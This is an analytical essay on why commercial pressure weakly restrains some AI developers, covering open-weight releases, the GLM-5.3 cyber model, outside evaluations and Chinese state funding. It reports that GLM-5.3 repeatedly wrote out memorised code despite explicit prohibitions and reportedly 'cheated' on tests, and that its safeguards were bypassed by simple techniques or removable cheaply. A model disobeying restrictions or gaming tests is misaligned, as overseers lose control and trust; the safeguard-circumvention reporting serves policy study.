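# AI developers that commercial pressure barely reaches, and what could restrain them instead

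## How is commercial pressure supposed to make AI developers careful?

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn from very large amounts of data how to write, program computers, answer questions and carry out tasks for users. Frontier models are among the most capable available at the time. The harm these models can do ranges from giving bad advice to helping with cyberattacks and, many researchers fear, with biological weapons. The law determines only part of what a developer spends on preventing that harm, and the rest depends largely on what the developer stands to gain or lose by spending it.

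Commercial pressure, or market discipline, is the penalty that customers, investors, lenders and insurers impose on a firm whose conduct they judge too risky. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue for relying on it more, alongside regulation, because insurance, auditing, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can all reward careful developers. They do not claim that markets are enough. One reason to doubt that they are is the insulated developer, which would lose little revenue, capital or insurance cover through unsafe conduct, so the threat of such losses would do little to restrain it. How much it would do depends on how market discipline works, which bank regulators have worked out in most detail.

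### The idea in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, bases its rules on three pillars: minimum capital (owners' money that absorbs losses), supervisors' review of each bank's risks, and public disclosure. The third pillar requires banks to publish figures on their capital and risks in a form that lets outsiders compare banks. The Committee's *Disclosure requirements* gives its aim as promoting market discipline. If a bank takes on a lot of risk, lenders should charge it more or stop lending to it. Its managers know this in advance and hold back. Crockett (2001), who then ran the Bank for International Settlements, wrote in *Market discipline and financial stability* that markets can raise the cost of a firm's funding or reduce the amount, and that the possibility of the firm failing backs up both.

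This works only under certain conditions. Hoggarth, Jackson and Nier (2003), in *Market Discipline*, name three:

1. Outsiders can see how much risk the bank runs relative to its capital.
2. They stand to lose money if it fails, since otherwise they have no reason to act on what they see.
3. Their response costs the bank enough to change its behaviour.

Crockett also says outsiders must be able to interpret the information correctly, which matters a good deal for AI because few investors understand it.

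The conditions can hold for one group of outsiders and fail for another at the same bank. Hoggarth and colleagues expect the strongest discipline from other banks, which know the business, could fail themselves if a large borrower failed, and can refuse a reckless bank the contracts it needs to hedge its risks. Small depositors with state-guaranteed savings have no such reason to pay attention. To judge whether the market disciplines a firm, one therefore has to ask which outsiders would notice recklessness, which would lose from it, and what they could withhold from the firm.

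The mechanism can fail even under good conditions. In *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*, Min (2015) examined prices that should have given warning before the financial crisis of 2007–08, including the rates on uninsured deposits, the rates banks charged each other and the cost of insuring against a bank's default. None signalled unusual danger until the crisis had begun in July 2007, although public evidence of rising risk went back to 2005. Min also points out that shareholders often want more risk, because they keep the gains if a gamble pays off and lose no more than their shares if it fails. Both problems have counterparts in AI.

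### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

The first condition is poorly met. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and public products. Companies usually don't release the details that would show whether a safeguard works, such as exact test conditions or results they chose not to publish. Some of these details must stay confidential because they are commercially or militarily sensitive. Users, investors and insurers therefore cannot check most of what a developer claims about its own safety. As a remedy, the paper proposes independent auditors with access to confidential material.

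Selling shares to the public forces some disclosure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of the prospectus that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published for its stock-market listing in October 2026 ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But a prospectus is meant to tell buyers of shares how they might lose money, and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it has little on the risks to everyone else. Readers also can't verify a safeguard from a warning. A developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to disclose even this much.

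### Customers

Customers can take away a developer's revenue, but how much that matters depends on who they are. The investment-data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them paid over $1 million a year each. Buyers of that size have lawyers and security staff, and they suffer directly if a model leaks their data or misleads their clients. Anthropic evidently takes the threat of losing customers seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns that a dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, drop the company or demand extra contractual protection. That dispute was about military use, not a safety failure, but reputational damage from a safety failure would lead to lost sales in the same way.

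Customers, though, punish only the harm and inconvenience they suffer themselves. Safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, also get in the way of legitimate work. A hospital that pays for a model is annoyed when a filter blocks its question about a toxin, but it may never be affected if the filter lets a poisoner through. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how Anthropic promoted new models in September by saying they would interrupt users less, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity. The percentages show that customers ask for fewer interruptions, but not whether the filters became more accurate or laxer.

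### Investors and lenders

Frontier developers need enormous sums of outside money, which gives investors leverage over them. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company. If they had valued it a fifth lower, the same money would have bought about 8.4%, leaving the existing owners with less. At worst, investors refuse to put in any money, and a company that spends more than it earns then has to shrink.

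Moreira Tomei and colleagues write an investor's judgement as a short formula:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return the investor expects, σ(X) measures how widely returns may vary around that average, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If careless conduct makes lawsuits or a ban more likely, E(X) falls, σ(X) may well rise, and the developer gets less for its shares. The formula also shows two limits of this pressure. E(X) includes only the investor's own returns, so it leaves out harm to third parties unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. λ also shrinks during a boom, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues note, and that is when developers raise the most money.

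Investors can also push for haste, as Min's bank shareholders did. Speaking in a personal capacity in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems, named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep developing a technology their own staff think could kill everyone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists extra safety testing as something that could affect its competitive position. Lenders should be stricter than shareholders, as the bank creditors of 2005 also had reason to be, because a loan pays the same interest however well the borrower's gamble turns out.

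### Insurers

An insurer can charge a careless client more, inspect its practices, demand changes before granting cover, or refuse to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the policies that matter most to AI developers: professional errors, general liability (injury and property damage) and cyber incidents. Business customers seldom deal with a developer that lacks general liability and cyber cover. Losing that cover would therefore also mean losing clients, so insurers and business customers reinforce each other's pressure on the developer. A developer without business clients escapes both kinds of pressure.

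Insurance also gives its holder less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets moral hazard.

AI developers have little insurance cover for catastrophes to lose. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payment for any single claim. The most cover that one company can assemble from commercial insurers is about $20 billion. Trout has an interest in this gap, as someone who works for a firm that insures AI and argues for compulsory catastrophe insurance, but Anthropic describes it similarly. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.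 An insurer therefore has good reason to care whether a chatbot gives wrong advice about refunds, but almost no reason to care about a disaster that its policy excludes. This means that Hoggarth and colleagues' second condition fails for the most harmful incidents.

### What a safer model is worth to its provider

The customers' channel has a formal treatment in Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical model of an AI supply chain. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build it into their products. Tsoy's illustration is a group of travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers false legal advice about cancelled bookings. The two sides earn:

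provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − provider's safety spending

firm's profit = sales − production costs − cost of safety accidents − access fee − firm's own safety spending

Only the second line includes the cost of accidents. When the chatbot goes wrong, the travel agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, and the provider loses nothing directly. The provider cares about safety because it affects the fee. It first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the fee. The firms then add safety training of their own, and finally compete for customers. A safer model saves each firm money on accidents and on its own training, so access is worth more, and the provider gets part of the gain through a higher fee.

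How large a part depends on its bargaining power, φ, a number between 0 (the firms keep the whole gain) and 1 (the provider takes it all). Suppose that the firms pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves. The amount of safety data the provider then collects is

n = (m · φ · ρ · r)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where m is the number of firms, r is what a piece of safety data costs a firm divided by what it costs the provider, and ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how well the provider's general-purpose data carries over to each firm's particular task. A value of 1 stands for the model as it is, with no added safety work, and n never goes lower. The provider does more when it serves more firms, since one round of training helps them all, and when it can claim more of the benefit.

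The level that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and the firms has the same formula without φ. Since φ is normally below 1, the provider collects too little data. For example, if ρ is one half, the exponent is 2, and a provider with half the bargaining power collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise combined profits. The downstream firms, by contrast, each want to look safer than their rivals, and competition generally drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

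If a provider collects no fee, safety spending only adds to its costs, so it maximises profit by spending nothing on safety. In the formula, n falls to its minimum when φ is 0. Providers of open-weight models are roughly in this position, because anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters (the numbers, or weights, that determine its behaviour), whatever its licence or training data. By contrast, users can reach a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners, who can charge for every use. The firms that use an open-weight model still protect themselves, so some safety remains. But in an appendix on open-weight models, Tsoy finds that total safety is generally lower, because nobody pays for the shared training that would have helped every user at once.

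The result is narrow in scope. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with everyday errors that more training data can reduce. Every user in Tsoy's model is a business with a reputation to protect, unlike a fraudster who downloads an AI model. Real developers that charge no access fees may also earn money from their AI models in other ways, or care about safety for reasons other than profit. Tsoy's model does establish that a provider that bears no accident costs itself has a commercial motive for safety only as far as safety raises what it can charge.

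### An invented example

Some round numbers, all invented, show how far the incentive can shrink. A safeguard lowers the chance of a serious incident in a given year from 5% to 2%. An incident drives away 20% of the developer's revenue for that year. The safeguard is then worth

(5% − 2%) × 20% × revenue × share of the loss that the developer bears itself

| Developer | Own loss in an incident | Value of the safeguard |
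|---|---|---|
| $10 billion in revenue, no backer | $2 billion | $60 million |
| $200 million in revenue, no backer | $40 million | $1.2 million |
| $200 million in revenue, backer covers 90% of the loss | $4 million | $0.12 million |

If the safeguard costs $5 million a year, only the first developer has a commercial reason to buy it. The first two have the same incentive relative to revenue, 0.6%. But much safety work costs about the same whatever the size of the firm, so it is commercially worth doing for a large seller but not for a small one. The third developer differs from the second only in having a backer, which divides its incentive by ten.

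These figures leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose an incident would also cost people who are neither customers nor investors $5 billion. The safeguard would then save them an average of $150 million a year (3% of $5 billion) in all three cases. That is 2.5 times what the safeguard is worth to the largest developer and 1,250 times what it is worth to the one with the backer. Even a developer fully exposed to the market therefore has too little incentive to use the safeguard, and insulation from the market widens that gap.

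### Who is insulated

Several kinds of developer are near the bottom of that table, for different reasons. Open-weight developers collect no access fee from people who run their models elsewhere, and those people can keep using the models whatever they think of the developer. State-backed developers depend on state money, state shareholders or subsidised computing, so they lose less if private investors withhold money. Whoever owns a state-directed developer, a government can set its goals or decide on its releases, and may accept a commercial loss for something it wants more. Developers with captive distribution reach people through a product they already use and seldom leave, such as a phone system, a search engine or a social network. Others have patient money, meaning a backer who will cover losses for years. Economists call the expectation of such help a soft budget constraint, and it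 weakens the threat of failure much as the expectation of a government rescue does for a bank.

Insulation from commercial pressure is a matter of degree. A backer may cover a tenth of a developer's loss or nine tenths, and can lose patience. An open-weight developer that also sells access to the same model on its own servers has customers who can leave. Even a company with a thousand large business clients is insulated from commercial pressure over catastrophes that its insurers exclude. Insulation describes only what a developer would lose, not how carefully it behaves.

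One firm can also fall under several kinds at once. A company that owns a social network might pay for its models with advertising revenue, offer them to users who came for something else, and also publish the weights. If a laboratory runs on state computing and gives its models away, neither its funders nor its users exert much commercial pressure. If either developer also sells a closed model to banks and hospitals, those clients may hold that product to a high standard but have no say over the rest.

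## Why does commercial pressure miss models that anyone can download?

The developer of a closed model knows which account sent each request, can block that account, and can replace the model with a safer version overnight. Its customers can stop paying. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses most of this control, and people who run their own copies usually have no payments to withhold.

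### What happens to a model after its release

The developer of an open-weight model posts its files in a public repository, where anyone can download them, usually under a standard licence and without contacting the developer. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model for free. People who download it can't put pressure on Z.ai by cancelling a contract or withholding payment, because they have no contract to cancel and owe the company nothing.

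The developer also learns little about who downloaded the model. Repositories count downloads, and Chinese models made up 41% of those on the leading repository over the past year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional investigation. But a download by a student who tries a model once counts the same as a download by a company that uses it to serve millions of people.

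Many users adapt a downloaded model by training it further on their own data, for instance so that it can answer questions about their products. The developer has no part in this. If the developer later improves the safeguards in the original model, the adapted copies don't get the improvement. Users can also train the safeguards out of a model, and the developer has no way of noticing.

An adapted model often gets a new name. The House Homeland Security Committee, which ran the congressional investigation with the House Select Committee on China, warns that companies can build such models into other products without disclosing where they came from. People who use those products don't know who the original developer is, so they can't hold its record against it. Z.ai has itself released a model anonymously. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that users of OpenRouter, a service that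 gives access to many developers' models, quickly took to a new model called Ox Alpha, which Z.ai then revealed to be its own GLM-5.3 Flash.

Users who lack powerful computers can turn to a third-party host, a company that stores or runs someone else's model. The host knows who the users are and bills them. Dina (2026) writes in *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* that Chinese laboratories earn almost nothing from this. The host may also take the blame for the model. Sarvam, an Indian laboratory with backing to build a national model, faced a backlash in India when it began reselling models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

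The developer also cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and delete the old files, but existing copies keep working. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that this is true even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Some copies run where no update could reach them. For example, the congressional investigators found a Chinese military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection.

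Market discipline would therefore work poorly even on an open-weight developer that wanted to respond to it. If its users become alarmed, the developer can make its next model safer, but it can't recall copies of the last one that people have already downloaded. A bank that alarms its lenders can reduce its existing risk by selling some of its risky loans.

### Three American companies that run Chinese models

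The congressional report, published on 20 November 2026, examines the use of Chinese models at three American companies. The Republican chairs of the two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wrote it. They argue that American companies are becoming dangerously dependent on Chinese AI and that the United States should build its own open-weight models, so their account of Beijing's intentions calls for some caution. The figures on the three companies are more reliable, because the companies supplied them in documents, written answers and briefings. The committees describe the cases as illustrative, and three cases can't establish how common such use is.

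| Company | Chinese models it runs | Scale | Has it paid the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb (short-term rentals) | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day; summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | No |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing and running costs for each family | No |
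| Anysphere (the Cursor coding platform) | Composer 2, built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 | Cursor's flagship model | Unclear |

Jones (2026) reported in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that the committees' first letters, in April, requested communications with Chinese model providers. Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer. So if Airbnb decided that Alibaba was reckless and stopped using its Qwen models, Alibaba would lose no fees.

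Even if Airbnb did pay, the sum might be small. Z.ai charges $1.40 for a million tokens (word fragments) that a customer sends to GLM-5.3, its current main model, and $4.40 for a million that the model writes. Suppose that each of Airbnb's 80,000 daily conversations took 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that Airbnb paid Z.ai's prices:

80,000 × (5,000 × $1.40 + 1,000 × $4.40) / 1,000,000 = $912 a day

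That is about $333,000 a year. The token counts are invented and could be several times too low. Still, a developer would need many customers of this size before the risk of losing them justified a safeguard that costs millions.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Being able to leave that easily normally gives a customer influence over its suppliers, but it gives DoorDash none over Chinese developers because DoorDash doesn't pay them.

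Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name. According to the committees, the public learned of its Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it, although Cursor's own technical report names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports whether Anysphere has paid Moonshot. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. It has not yet made a decision or set a timetable. If it goes ahead, Moonshot will lose a prominent user, but Anysphere's stated reason is "geopolitical risk", which Moonshot can't reduce by testing its models more thoroughly. The threat therefore gives Moonshot no incentive to be careful.

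Companies have some reasons of their own to care how a downloaded model behaves. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which may later harm a company that ships the code. A company can reduce other concerns by running the model itself. The committees accept that Airbnb greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China by keeping its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. Neither concern covers what a stranger might do with another copy of the same weights.

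The three cases suggest that buyers look after their own security but don't press the developer about its wider conduct. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, takes a harsher view. He is quoted in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) as saying that companies and utilities will always ignore security and safety to save on upfront costs. Airbnb's choice of servers shows that this isn't always true.

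### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

An open-weight developer may still hold back for reasons other than commercial pressure. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would wait two weeks to release the weights because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2 more training, including practice at security tasks in controlled environments, rather than training a new model from scratch. The company wanted the model to be better at finding flaws, but its ability to exploit them also rose, by more than the company had intended. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and prove that they are real, Z.ai measured 84.5% for GLM-5.3, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires a model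 to attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 reached 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4% but well short of Mythos 5's 78.0%.

Z.ai said it needed the two weeks for safety evaluations and what eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* calls security hardening. According to KrASIA, Z.ai would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users in the meantime. Everyone else could already use GLM-5.3 for other work, by subscription or by paying for each token. GLM-5.3 was a closed model for those two weeks, so Z.ai could watch how people used it and cut off their access.

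The company also argued that the release would help defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Hugging Face, which runs a large model repository, had already used GLM-5.2 defensively, to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models stopped them from helping. An open-weight model with weaker safeguards can be the better product for a customer in that position.

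Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, but it published them anyway. From then on, its list of trusted partners applied only to its own service.

American competitors objected, and on 17 August Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably speed up the growth of threats. But an earlier alarm, about Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, had looked exaggerated. In July two government bodies that test AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly evaluated it on 41 ExploitBench tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution (making the target run any code the attacker chooses), while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average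 of 20 tasks.

### What outside testers found

GLM-5.3 did much better than Kimi K3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts at each task. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, an analyst at the research group Epoch AI, still places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models.

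Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same benchmark, and its 30 October results appear in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The 41 tasks concern known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Chrome and other browsers. A model gets one attempt at each task, with up to 300 exchanges, and submits its attack code to a tool that runs it and scores the result. Arbitrary code execution earns the full 16 points.

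At first GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, below its predecessor's 2.80. Its logs contained no use of the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any working code it had written there earned no points. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether the model gets its earlier reasoning back at each step, and then retested both GLM models.

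| Model | Average score out of 16 | Tasks at the highest of five levels | Tasks at the third level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |

The institute did not retest Claude with the new settings, so that comparison is not exact. The result for GLM-5.3 looks robust, though, because Z.ai's own figure works out at about 8.70 points, close to the Japanese one. CAISI's figure is higher, partly because it counted the best of three attempts. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 each.

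The Japanese testers caution that they attacked V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, and that the flaws were public, so GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses or attack code for them. But a poor score would not prove a model harmless either, because attackers can change its tools and settings until it works. A buyer or insurer who had relied on the score of 0.61 from the institute's first run would have badly underestimated GLM-5.3, and few of them could have found the mistake. The institute also mentions a reported case in which attackers ran an open-weight model inside a cloud account they had hijacked. In such a case, even the host is a victim, and the developer has no account to close.

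Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, in 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. The model had to choose a way into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

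In a separate test, Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. This supports the Japanese institute's concern about prior exposure, although Irregular has seen the same thing in closed models. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly wrote out memorised code when the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. Paying customers might well punish this defect, because a company that gives the model access to its own systems has a direct interest in whether it follows restrictions.

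Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, published the most critical assessment of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks without human help. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do this, five months earlier, but Anthropic had given it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders.

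Anthropic stands to gain if customers and regulators come to see open weights as dangerous, and it was about to sell shares to the public. Government tests support its findings on capability, so those hardly depend on its word. Its findings on safeguards have some outside support, but less. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 tasks. The congressional report estimates that it costs about $4,400 to lower the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The testers used different requests, which probably explains why Irregular saw no refusals from a model that refused 95% of the time in another test. The comparison with Claude deserves the most caution, since Anthropic designed the tests and applied them to its own product.

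Part of the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude would exist no matter how careful Z.ai had been. A closed developer can run filters and monitoring on its own servers, while a downloaded model has only the safeguards trained into its weights, plus any the user adds. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had already reported mixed results on that model's safeguards and security. Developers of downloadable models also have less reason to spend more on safeguards, because one that costs millions to build protects little if anyone can remove it for a few thousand dollars.

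### How open-weight developers earn money

Most open-weight developers still have some income they could lose, mainly from selling access to models on their own servers. Z.ai's subscriptions for programmers cost between $18 and $168 a month, and other customers pay by the token. These customers use the same weights as people who download the model, so some of the safety work that keeps them as customers benefits both groups. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to respect restrictions more reliably, every copy downloaded afterward would include the improvement.

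Z.ai's customers, like Anthropic's, have little reason to ask for stricter filters against misuse. A developer that wants to protect its hosted service can put filters on its servers, but those filters don't cover copies of the model that other people download and run. Third-party hosts also put pressure on the developer's prices, because they can offer the same model without having paid to develop it.

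Licences could bring in more revenue. Some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The bank Goldman Sachs expects that developers may go further and charge cloud companies for hosting their models, which it calls "paid weights". In Tsoy's model, the provider lost its incentive without an access fee, and paid weights would restore that fee. A cloud company that pays for a model could demand safety improvements or take its money elsewhere, and the developer would know who its largest users were. Paid weights are still a forecast, though, and a fee for large hosts wouldn't affect a criminal who runs a private copy.

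A developer can also keep its best models closed. Airbnb and many others download Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, but Alibaba released its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, without the weights. With Qwen3-Max, Alibaba has the same relationship with customers as any closed developer, and the same power to correct mistakes. However, customers who trust Qwen3-Max have no particular reason to care what happens to the models Alibaba gives away.

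Pressure from investors is also growing. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In September, DeepSeek reportedly hired underwriters for a listing in Shanghai, with a funding round that would value it at about $74 billion (Peng, *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, 2026). A month later, Peng reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from the technology company Tencent (*DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, 2026). But leading Chinese developers don't depend on private investors alone, because state funds and state shareholders help cover their losses.

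Z.ai's share price gives some evidence that its investors reward capability. By late June it had risen more than 2,000% since the listing, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming close to the leading American models. On 14 August, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and the delay, it fell 3.6%. One day's movement proves little, since investors may have disliked the delay, expected a stronger model or taken profits.

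Commercial pressure could explain the delay. Z.ai had reasons to reassure the customers and shareholders it does have, and a serious attack in the first days after release would have embarrassed it. The delay also cost Z.ai little and may even have earned it money, because no other host could compete to sell access to GLM-5.3 while Z.ai held back the weights. Warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also a form of advertising.

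Governments gave Z.ai other reasons for caution. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models, and Z.ai was already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms it names. In a July speech, Chinese President Xi Jinping had called for openness in AI and for keeping it secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. A company that expects its government to tighten the rules has reason to look responsible before that happens. Z.ai's staff may also have wanted to give software makers time to fix the flaws the model had found.

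Z.ai has published nothing that distinguishes between these motives. If its customers and shareholders helped cause the delay, they got two weeks of extra testing and a model whose safeguards, by Anthropic's count, still failed at least 64% of the time. They could have asked for more during those two weeks, while Z.ai still held the only copy. A customer who read Anthropic's findings in September and cancelled a subscription would have cost Z.ai up to $168 a month, without affecting any downloaded copy.

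## How do state money and state direction change a developer's incentives?

A government can fund an AI developer, and it can tell one what to build or when to publish. Either can happen without the other, though critics of Chinese AI often treat them as one thing. A state-owned bank may lend to a start-up without caring what models it builds, and a regulator may be able to block a release by a company with no state shareholding. State money mainly weakens commercial pressure, whereas state direction can make a developer more or less careful.

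### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai worked out what the expectation of state money does to a firm. Normally a firm that keeps spending more than it earns runs out of cash and closes. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, examined firms in Hungary, Yugoslavia and China for which this threat had weakened because someone else, usually the state, paid for the excess. The state could do so through subsidies, tax exemptions or lenient credit. The process runs as follows:

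1. A firm spends more than it earns.
2. The state covers the difference, and the firm survives.
3. Its managers come to expect the same next time.
4. Prices now matter less to their survival, so they respond to them less.

Kornai argues that the more likely managers think a rescue is, the softer their budget constraint. His later essay, *Soft budget constraint*, adds that single bailouts do not create the problem by themselves. By the same reasoning, a fixed grant doesn't soften the constraint either, because a company that receives 100 million yuan and expects nothing more still bears every further loss itself. Showing that a developer has a soft budget constraint therefore requires evidence that it can expect more money when its losses grow.

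An AI developer with that expectation can spend years on research that earns nothing, and it loses little if a release frightens customers away. In the earlier invented example, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a serious incident by three percentage points was worth only $0.12 million to a developer whose backer was certain to cover 90% of its $40 million loss. If its managers think the chance of rescue is only 50%, the developer's expected loss from an incident rises from $4 million to $22 million, and the safeguard is worth $0.66 million, still far below its $5 million cost.

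The calculation changes if the backer might walk away because of the incident. Suppose the state's support is worth $1 billion, and there is a one-in-four chance that an incident would end it. The safeguard is then worth an additional

3% × 25% × $1 billion = $7.5 million

which is more than it costs. A developer that depends on the state has a lot to lose by displeasing it, so its incentives depend largely on whether the state would punish carelessness.

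### What the Chinese state pays for

The fourth finding of the congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models is that China, with the support of state policy and capital, deliberately distributes open-weight models to make other countries dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee writes that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses.

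Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* traces China's state money through government guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries the government wants to develop. By the end of 2024, these funds had commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) across all industries. Private venture capital had become scarce by then, and state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds that year. Caixin's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) describes plans for a large investment instrument financed by three state policy banks. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch 'Token Loans' to Fund AI Firms* (2026) reports that state-owned lenders now offer credit based on a company's computing power and the number of tokens it processes.

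| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Industry Investment Fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Young companies across the AI supply chain |
| National venture capital guidance fund, 2025 | 100 billion yuan | AI, chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals and other sectors |
| Third phase of the national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
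| Policy-bank instrument, planned in 2025 | 500 billion yuan, of which 100 billion for private firms | Several sectors, including AI |
| Token loans and computing credit, 2026 | Typically several million yuan per borrower | AI-related companies with few physical assets |

Most of this money doesn't go to the companies that train frontier models. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study of 13 listed Chinese firms, finds that the industry relies mainly on share sales and bank loans. Rhodium expects that even a more aggressive state programme would concentrate on chips rather than frontier laboratories. The token loans are also tiny. At the rate Z.ai lost money in the first half of 2026, a loan of 5 million yuan would have covered its losses for less than half a day.

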